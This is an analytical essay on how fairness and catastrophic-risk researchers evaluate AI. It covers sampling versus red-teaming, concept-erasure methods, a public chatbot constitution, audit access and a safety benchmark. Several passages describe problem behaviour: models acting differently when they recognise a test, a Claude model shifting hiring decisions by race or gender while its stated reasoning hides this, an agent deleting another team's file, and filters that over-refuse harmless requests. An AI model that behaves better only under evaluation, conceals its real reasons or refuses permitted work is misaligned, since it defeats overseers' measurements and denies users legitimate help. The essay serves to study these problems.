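Catastrophic-risk researchers search for failures instead of sampling at random. Red-teaming uses people or other models to provoke misbehavior in a system, and one success may be enough to delay a release.

Red-teaming is poorly suited to small harms spread over many people, though. Imagine that an AI writing assistant makes women's job applications slightly less confident, which lowers their chance of an interview from 22% to 20%. No single letter would look shocking to a red-teamer, but a million women who each sent one application would lose about 20,000 interviews. To detect the gap, a researcher needs a large sample from each group. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

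*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two interview rates. This gives about 6,500 applications per group. A thousand test questions would probably miss the gap, and a developer who did not use statistics might mistake the miss for good news.

A mixed team would need both methods, because improving one does not make up for lacking the other. The hardest cases are harms that are both rare and concentrated in one group, such as a jailbreak that works only in a language few of the testers speak. Random sampling would include too few speakers of that language, and red-teamers might never test in it.

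### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to use this knowledge to behave differently. They cite an experiment in which models, when asked, were good at distinguishing transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary conversations. This result shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they change their behaviour when they do.

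If they did, the effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model lies in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it does not, and it recognises 80% of the test cases:

measured rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its users experience the 10% rate, more than three times the rate measured in the test. If the next version recognises 95% of test cases and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developers would seem to have nearly halved the problem, but the model would treat its users the same as before.

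The usual checks might not catch this. Repeating the test would give about 2.8% again, so the test would look reliable. Another deception test might give a similar result if the model recognised both equally often, which would suggest convergent validity. Predictive validity is more useful because it compares the score with behaviour outside the test.

Standard measurement theory assumes that the thing being measured doesn't respond strategically, but social scientists have encountered cases where it does. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, people overstate their height on dating websites, probably on purpose, and men do so more often and by larger amounts than women. More data from the same websites would not remove the error. The example involves both fields' concerns, because the people being measured distort the result and men distort it more than women.

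Researchers can try to make tests look less like tests. The MASK team avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and "Alice, Charlie, and Bob" because a model might infer from them that nobody would really be deceived. By that standard, BBQ's question about Maria and John at the gym looks very much like a test. Researchers usually discuss evaluation awareness in connection with scheming, but it could affect bias tests at least as much.

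A joint team could study whether models recognise tests by giving them the same bias and deception problems in two versions, one written like an exam and the other like an ordinary request. Different answers would show that test-like wording had an effect, but the team would still need to check whether the models had recognised a test or were just better at handling one kind of writing. The method covers only the cues the team thinks of, so finding no difference would not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

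### A common method

Wallach and colleagues want AI researchers to treat evaluation as social science. For a mixed team, the most useful part of their proposal is that it separates definitions from the instruments that measure them. If a definition exists only inside a scoring program, only engineers can challenge it. A lawyer or a disabled user may have little to say about the program, but can tell whether a definition of demeaning language has missed something, such as calling disabled people "inspirational".

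Catastrophic-risk researchers would also benefit from a written definition. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) finds that most deception benchmarks focus on invented statements and cover omissions and misleading emphasis far less. It also argues that strategic deception is harder to measure than false output because the tester has to show that the behaviour serves a goal. A written definition would at least make clear which of these a test covers.

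Some evidence suggests that one vocabulary can describe both fields' tests. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven design choices, including setting, interaction length and scoring method, and applies them to a hypothetical fairness evaluation and three real evaluations of biological threats. This shows that the tests' designs can be compared, but not that their results should be combined.

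*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what happens after a test. It draws three lessons from older industries: measurements should reflect real use, researchers should keep revising them, and someone has to pay for institutions that do the work. The contributors include Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, so the idea has some appeal among both fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers.

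Their best example for a mixed team is a rare side effect of COVID-19 vaccines. An American database of reported problems helped researchers link the vaccines to myocarditis, or heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Monitoring after release revealed a harm that was both rare and unequal. A similar system for AI could collect reports of both biased and dangerous answers.

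Monitoring is a weaker answer to loss of control. Carmakers learned from crashes, but researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a test meant to prevent one works. Weidinger and colleagues reply, correctly, that regulators require staged trials for drugs and that engineers simulate aircraft before anyone flies in them. But those engineers understand the physics of flight far better than anyone understands how a model will behave with new abilities. Catastrophic-risk researchers would have to use smaller incidents, such as an agent deleting another team's file, as imperfect evidence about larger ones.

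Cost is another obstacle. Running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Shared data would help. Desai and colleagues have released every model's output and score on each question in their study, so a researcher with a new test can run it on a few of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. In Star and Griesemer's terms, such a collection would be a repository, like the museum at Berkeley.

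Both proposals rely on argument, without experimental evidence that following them helps teams build better tests. Wallach and colleagues concede that persuading machine-learning researchers to adopt their framework will take a lot of work. The framework can't resolve disagreements over which concepts are worth measuring, though it makes such disagreements easier to see.

### One benchmark for both?

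Roytburg and Miller hope that their proposed joint benchmark for jailbreaks and group fairness would force researchers to confront the trade-off between preventing harm and keeping models useful. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give a reason to expect safeguards to conflict: they quote earlier research that found methods for reducing toxic speech made models biased against marginalised groups. They recommend studying how the two fields' safeguards interact and who bears the harm.

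One objection to combining the results into a single score is that it would hide the trade-off. To see how, suppose a filter rates how dangerous each request is and blocks everything above a cutoff. The ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for dangerous requests, 0 for harmless requests from speakers of dialect A, and 0.5 for harmless requests from speakers of dialect B, because the filter rates their wording as slightly more dangerous. The single score is the average of the percentage of dangerous requests blocked and 100 minus the gap between the dialects in the percentage of harmless requests blocked.

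| Cutoff | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests refused (A) | Harmless requests refused (B) | Gap in points | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 89.9 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 | 92.1 |
| 1 | 98% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 91.4 |
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The filter has the same bias against dialect B in every row except the last, but the gap between dialects widens as the developers make the filter stricter. The single score, which is highest for a system that refuses every request, barely reflects this. Between cutoffs of 2 and 1, the score changes by less than two points, while the share of harmless requests from dialect B speakers that the filter refuses rises from about 7% to 31%.

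Roytburg and Miller's wording suggests a pass mark for each property rather than an average, which is better because a model could not make up for unfairness by blocking more attacks. But the system that refuses everything would still pass, and a company could close the gap by refusing more harmless requests from speakers of dialect A. The benchmark therefore needs a third measure, over-refusal, or how often a model refuses harmless requests from anyone. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, so those two scores would partly cancel out if added together.

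A single score can help people make a decision. Doctors combine five signs of a newborn's health into one Apgar score to decide quickly whether the baby needs help, and a company also has to decide whether to release a model. Bean and colleagues allow for combined measures when no single one is adequate, but they advise benchmark designers to measure each component separately. To follow this advice, designers of the joint benchmark would write one set of requests in several dialects and publish the whole table of results.

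Somebody would still have to choose the cutoff, and two people who read the table correctly could choose differently. A person who fears one catastrophic answer might choose 1, while a person who thinks about everyone the filter wrongly turns away might choose 2.

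## What happened when tools and data crossed between the communities?

Researchers can download a dataset or copy a method from the other community without working with anyone in it, whereas a joint benchmark requires collaboration. Several datasets and methods have crossed between the fields this way, sometimes without their creators' involvement. The best-documented cases concern gender and race, and most involve interpretability, which is research on what happens inside AI models.

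### A dataset about biased hiring

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the kind of software recruiters increasingly rely on to find candidates would recognise men's and women's occupations equally well. The team collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from professors to rappers. They removed the sentence that stated each person's occupation and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest.

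For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the true positive rate, the share of people in it whom the classifier correctly identifies. The rate tended to be higher for whichever gender already dominated the occupation. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and the software recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. A recruiter who relies on it will find 12 women and 64 men, so women's share drops from 20% to about 16%. The researchers connected this to the idea in political philosophy that it is wrong to harm people in a way that builds on past injustice and makes it worse.

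Deleting names and pronouns helped only a little. With the simplest type of classifier, the correlation between the gender gap and women's share of an occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. The team compared this to an orchestra that holds auditions behind a curtain but can still hear the candidates' shoes.

Researchers from Microsoft Research, LinkedIn and two universities wrote the paper and presented it at the conference now called FAccT. One of them, Hanna Wallach, later argued for treating AI evaluation as social science. The researchers warned that the dataset's two gender labels leave out people who fit neither.

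### Deleting a gender shortcut

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the same biographies for a different purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They kept only male professors and female nurses, and trained a classifier on top of a small language model to tell the two professions apart. The classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone.

The researchers chose this extreme case partly because it resembles the problem of reward-seeking, where the training data may not show whether a system aims for approval or for good answers. Here gender corresponds to approval, and profession corresponds to the good answers that developers want.

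Their procedure, SHIFT, removes the shortcut without using any new labelled examples:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, into a sum of simpler features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes many of them possible to interpret.
2. The researchers estimate how much each feature affects the classifier, by approximating what would happen if they set it to zero. They found 67 features that mattered.
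3. A person looks at the text that activates each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. They set those features to zero and can then retrain the classifier on the original biased data.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about half the time.

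| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, even though it had still never seen a labelled female professor or male nurse. When the researchers deleted the 55 features that most helped predict gender on the balanced data, instead of relying on human judgement, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst-off group was only 62.9%.

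The experiment was easy in some respects. The model was tiny, the professions were very different, and most people can recognise a feature that responds to "she". A feature that responds to a midwifery ward would be harder, because it relates to both nursing and gender. A feature that represents the overseer's approval might be harder still, since nobody knows what text would reveal it.

Alignment grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for part of this work. None of the people who built the dataset were on the team, but team member Yonatan Belinkov had co-written *Shielded Representations* (2023), which introduced a method for removing sensitive attributes from a model's representations.

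The dataset kept some of its original meaning. In a choice between two professions, accuracy for female professors is the same as women's true positive rate, so the team's "worst-off group" measure is close to what De-Arteaga and colleagues cared about. But the team used only two of the 28 occupations and did not ask whether software adds to existing inequality.

### From an experiment to a routine score

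Other researchers then turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, and *SAEBench* (2025) included the test in a larger benchmark. The score is

(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the intended label. With the figures in the table, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. A high score means that the autoencoder has put gender and profession into separate features, so that researchers can delete one without damaging the other.

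The language model's judgements made fairly little difference. Scores with and without them correlated at 0.81, and a faster version of the test leaves them out. This is sensible if the aim is to compare hundreds of autoencoders, but it also removes the step in which someone had to think about what counts as an unfair reason for calling a person a nurse.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later applied the test to combinations of autoencoders, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) adopted it for models shrunk to save computing power. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the original analysis of the biography classifier with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. All three papers concern the quality of autoencoders. The score may have reasonable construct validity for that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of fairness,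 since an autoencoder could separate professors from nurses perfectly and do badly on the other occupations.

### Erasing a concept with linear algebra

Bias researchers had meanwhile developed their own way to remove information about gender from a model. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, *x*. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight from a second list, *w*, adds up the results (*w*·*x*) and compares the total with a cutoff. If the classifier can predict gender, its weights point in a direction that carries information about gender.

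Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed that direction:

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

After this edit, *w*·*x*′ is zero for every text, so the classifier can no longer use it to predict gender. A new classifier can often predict gender from another direction, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one, removed its direction too, and repeated the process.

They tested the method on the Bias in Bios data, using representations from BERT, an older language model, and trained 300 classifiers one after another. The gender gap in true positive rates, measured as a root mean square across occupations, fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy at predicting occupations also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

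Removing hundreds of directions can also destroy useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing one well-chosen direction gave comparable protection to 35 rounds of the earlier method in a test on individual words, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) then proved in *LEACE* that a concept is linearly erased, meaning that a linear classifier can learn nothing about it, if and only if every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are enough because they give every weighted sum of the representation's coordinates the same average in every group, so a linear classifier trained in a standard way cannot beat one that ignores the text.

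Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the smallest one of its type, measured by the average squared change to the representations. For a concept with two groups, their formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *d* × [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

Here *μ* is the average of all texts, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. This version assumes that Σ has an inverse. The fraction estimates how far a text leans towards one group, and the formula subtracts *d* multiplied by this fraction. This reduces the difference between the group averages by exactly *d*, so they end up equal.

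For example, suppose each text has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated, and there are as many women as men. The average is (3, 5) for women and (1, 5) for men. The formula sets the first number to 2 for every text and leaves the second unchanged, so a text at (4, 7) moves to (2, 7).

On the biographies, LEACE cut the gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and reduced accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues also used it to study how language models work. When they erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no effect, so the model evidently relied on the part-of-speech information.

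In this case, Shauli Ravfogel, who led the 2020 work, also co-wrote LEACE with researchers from EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models. The team still applied the method to fairness, measuring the same gender gap as De-Arteaga and colleagues.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee is exact but narrow. Suppose one of the numbers is always 0 for men, and is −1 for half of women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but checking whether the number is 0 reveals every person's gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had found something similar in their test on words. After their edits, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

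Equal averages across a whole dataset can also hide differences within each occupation. Here is an invented example in which the erasure looks perfect overall:

| | Average for nurses | Average for professors | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (80 nurses, 20 professors) | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Men (20 nurses, 80 professors) | 2 | 7 | 6 |

A classifier that looks only at nurses can still use this number to tell women from men, partly because the overall averages were made equal. Professors have higher numbers and most of the men are professors, so the averages can match only if women have higher numbers than men in the same job.

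This probably helps explain an awkward result in the LEACE experiments. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier after the erasure, its accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, but the gender gap went back up from 0.084 to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. The classifier was linear, so it could not have used the more complicated kind of leak.

Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2020 and trained each of their classifiers on people from a single occupation. The standard LEACE formula does not include that refinement. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset, but addresses the problem by adding a separate requirement within each category of the task. Researchers concerned with sensitive attributes are therefore still using and correcting the method. Other researchers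 have built on its mathematics. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and its successor SPLINCE, which also protects information needed for the main task, as special cases of a wider framework.

### From refusal to hiring

The clearest case of a tool moving from safety research to a fairness problem is a study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Safety researchers had found that they could control whether a model refuses requests by editing one direction in its activations. Karvonen and Marks applied a version of this technique to race and gender.

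Karvonen and Marks first tested a simpler remedy, telling the model not to discriminate, which earlier studies had found almost eliminated bias. They gave models real CVs, changed only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. They tried four warnings against discrimination, and the models showed little bias in this simple setting.

They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, even with the warnings still in place. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from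 Meta's description of its culture did not eliminate the bias.

Asking models to explain their decisions was no safeguard either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. Deleting names might not help in practice, because some models also favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups at historically Black colleges.

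The internal edit was more reliable. Karvonen and Marks computed a model's average activations for two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*. They then changed every activation *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the groups. If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 4, every activation moves to 3. The model can still read the applicant's name, but in this direction all applicants look the same. Setting the value to zero instead, as in SHIFT, had badly damaged some models in early tests.

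The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked even for the college groups, although the researchers had found the direction in a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

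This is good evidence that the warnings were fragile and the edit less fragile. However, the models are now out of date, and the CVs came without detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could test it only on open models. An employer using a closed model would have to persuade its provider to make the edit.

Karvonen was an independent researcher and Marks worked at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy again provided funding. Both had previously used gender bias to test interpretability tools. Marks led SHIFT, and Karvonen helped turn it into an automatic score. Their hiring study also borrowed from discrimination research, including its method of changing only the names on CVs. It is less clear whether fairness researchers or employers have used the edit since.

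### Where interpretability stands now

Interpretability researchers have become less confident that they can fully explain a neural network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team had moved from that goal to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more problems. The hiring study had already found an everyday example of a problem that such readers would miss.

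Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that most individual neurons in current models are understandable and that the confusion in early models came largely from fixable design problems. If he is right, a method like SHIFT might not need autoencoders. Marks and colleagues tried using neurons in 2024 but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. However, Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and the model in SHIFT was very small.

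Some newer tools could be useful for fairness research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from that description. The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, including gender and occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention one.

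A fairness researcher could use such a tool to check whether a hiring model internally represents an applicant's race. To test whether race affected the decision, she would still need to change the applicant's name or edit the model's activations and see whether the answer changed. The team has released its code and versions for popular open models, so researchers outside Anthropic can try it.

### What can artefacts carry without people?

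Labels and formulas are easy to reuse without contacting the people who made them. Marks and colleagues did not need De-Arteaga's help to know which biographies described women, and a reader can check the proof behind LEACE on their own. The reasons for collecting the data are easier to overlook, because nobody needs them to calculate a score.

By Star's criteria, a boundary object has to meet a specific need in each group's work. Bias in Bios does this for researchers who study occupational bias, but for autoencoder researchers it is mainly a convenient test that they could replace. *SAEBench* also runs the same test on Amazon product reviews, and would probably lose little without the biographies. LEACE fits these criteria better, since researchers use it both to protect sensitive attributes and to find out what models rely on.

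Researchers pass on warnings about a dataset less reliably than the data itself, because they include a warning only if they think it matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues cautioned against treating gender as binary, but the later tests kept the two labels because only those were available. Karvonen and Marks did repeat the caution about their own study and called for work on other groups.

The meaning of "bias" also changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues were most concerned about errors that add to an existing inequality. Karvonen and Marks counted any difference in interview rates as bias, whichever group it favoured. Many of their CVs came from information technology, where women are underrepresented, so a preference for women would not compound the imbalance in the way *Bias in Bios* describes. It could still be unfair to the men who lost interviews, and it might be illegal. An employer cannot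 decide whether to use the edit from its formula alone, because the formula works equally well under either view of fairness.

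## What happened when people from both communities worked together?

People on the same project have to agree on what counts as unfair or dangerous, or find a way to work without agreeing. Few joint projects have published enough detail to show how they did this. Some teams that appear to include people from both communities turn out not to.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe some practical signs that groups are working together. The groups jointly define a problem, design tests or standards, or organise a structured argument about where they differ. A long list of authors or member organisations doesn't show that any of this happened.

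### A public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had run public assemblies on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented the results at FAccT. Two people from each organisation led the work. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the public's contributions, and Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models.

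The project combined an alignment technique with public participation, which appears mostly in fairness research, though neither partner is a fairness research group in the narrow sense. The technique, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, so developers need fewer human raters. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

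The public version took five steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the United States by age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily by race, which the company's tools did not cover. All of them had read about or discussed generative AI, because people in earlier trials had found the task confusing.
2. Participants voted on one another's statements on a website called Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
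3. The moderators removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or nonsensical, which left 275.
4. The team selected the statements with the broadest agreement, merged similar ones and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

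The fourth step needed a rule for combining votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. The team then scored each statement as follows:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 65% of the participants. If 87% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. If 99% of group A and 65% of group B agree with another, overall support is also about 87%, but the score is only 0.64. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in. This score gives the smaller group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which praises the project, is not quite right to call it "a kind of rule by the majority".

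But the protection works only for minorities large and distinctive enough for Polis to detect. If 2% of participants strongly objected to a statement and were spread across both groups, their votes would hardly affect the score. The team also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so nobody checked whether a particular minority had lost out.

The rule kept out of the constitution both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual preferences and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The partners reached a consensus partly by leaving out what people disagreed about, which is sensible for a first experiment but gives the chatbot little guidance on those questions. The team also set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

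About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The two models performed almost equally well on most tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
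| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap in the last row only just significant. They also label that row "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it is unclear which model people found safer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same experiment, reports no significant difference.

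On BBQ, a test of stereotyping, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. Some of it may reflect a general tendency not to take sides, since BBQ rewards a model for declining to choose when it lacks information. The public model also declined to give political opinions more often. But when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

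The experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution. It shows that changing the principles changed the model, but not that public involvement caused the drop in bias. A different set of principles written by Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much.

Anthropic later added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Other researchers have worked on the method's weaknesses. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to draw principles from people's reasons for preferring an answer, as well as from their general values.

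This project passes the rough test of integration. The partners would have had an opinion survey without the training, and another version of Anthropic's model without the public's statements. The work also depended on close contact between people. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without help from the technique's original developers. In an early attempt, a model answered "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful answers, because the team had weighted harmlessness too heavily.

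However, the project only partly joined the two fields. None of its tests covered dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so it is better evidence about combining alignment methods with fairness concerns than about catastrophic risk.

### Two papers at the fairness conference

In June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at FAccT. The paper is about AI systems that act on their own, which catastrophic-risk researchers worry about. They described the paper as a continuation of fairness researchers' efforts to anticipate harms.

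Of the 22 authors, Alan Chan, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj did most to set the direction, and 11 people did most of the writing. One author, John Burden, worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Most of the others worked at universities or AI institutes that do many kinds of research, so their affiliations don't show how many had a background in fairness. The paper was clearly written for fairness researchers, but calling the team evenly mixed would be a guess.

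Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition of an agent. A system becomes more agentic, in their account, as it gains four characteristics:

- people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it
- it affects the world without a person in between
- it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective
- it makes decisions that depend on one another, or plans far ahead

With a search engine, for example, a person writing a literature review still has to choose and read the papers. A more agentic system would take the topic and produce the review. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space has at least the first three characteristics.

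An obvious objection from fairness researchers was that talk of powerful machines shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them. Gebru and colleagues also made this objection to the pause letter. Chan and colleagues reply that a company can be responsible for an agent, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can share the blame and software cannot, but this difference seems to leave more of the blame with the company. Chan and colleagues add that people who rule out agency in machines may not notice when they are handing their own agency over to them.

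They also connect the harms that the two fields study. One of their examples is evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. No single decision looks disastrous, but the total effect is large and difficult to reverse. Another concern is that communities could lose the power to govern themselves as automated systems make more decisions. A fairness researcher can read this as a question about who holds power, while a catastrophic-risk researcher can see it as an early form of losing control.

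The paper by Chan and colleagues is probably the clearest example of critical bridging among these cases, because it defines a shared problem and answers the other side's strongest complaint. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents. But a citation is weak evidence that the argument changed anyone's mind.

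Chan and Krueger also wrote a paper with 19 others for the next year's FAccT, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). It is about how much of a system an outside auditor needs to see, and it distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last two columns below give an example of how each field might use them.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Checking a bank's software for bias | Checking a chatbot for dangerous abilities |
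|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen inputs | Submit matching applications from two neighbourhoods | Ask for help with a weapon |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | See which applicants were close to approval | See how close the model came to helping |
| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Look for information about race inside the model | Retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
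| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents and internal test results | Check which groups the data leaves out | Check what the developers' own tests found |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and developers who know the tests can adjust its answers to pass them. Companies may worry that wider access would cause their models to leak. One solution is to let auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

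The paper isn't good evidence of a mixed team, despite where it appeared. Its authors worked at MIT, Harvard, Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other institutions, none of which is a fairness research group, and one of them, Max Tegmark, co-founded the institute that published the pause letter. The paper did draw on fairness research, including work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others on the limits of algorithmic audits.

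*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) later defended black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because such access shows how a system behaves in practice, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. They could still lead to different advice if a company offered only black-box access.

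Access for auditors is a promising joint cause because both fields want it from the same companies. Each field can use the access for its own tests, so the two don't have to agree on which harms matter most, and they could campaign together and then go back to working separately.

### Twelve hazards in one benchmark

AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots respond safely to dangerous or undesirable requests, came from a much larger collaboration. MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, developed it through a working group that anyone could join. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers were involved.

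*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from companies such as NVIDIA, Google and Meta, many universities, and smaller organisations including SaferAI and Tattle Civic Tech. Volunteers led eight workstreams, and the group chose the hazards by consensus. Three outside suppliers wrote most of the test prompts, and MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

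The first full version covers 12 hazards. Some are central to catastrophic-risk research, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and others are closer to fairness research, such as hate. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in a practice set and another 1,000 in a confidential set for official grades. Companies get an overall grade and one for each hazard.

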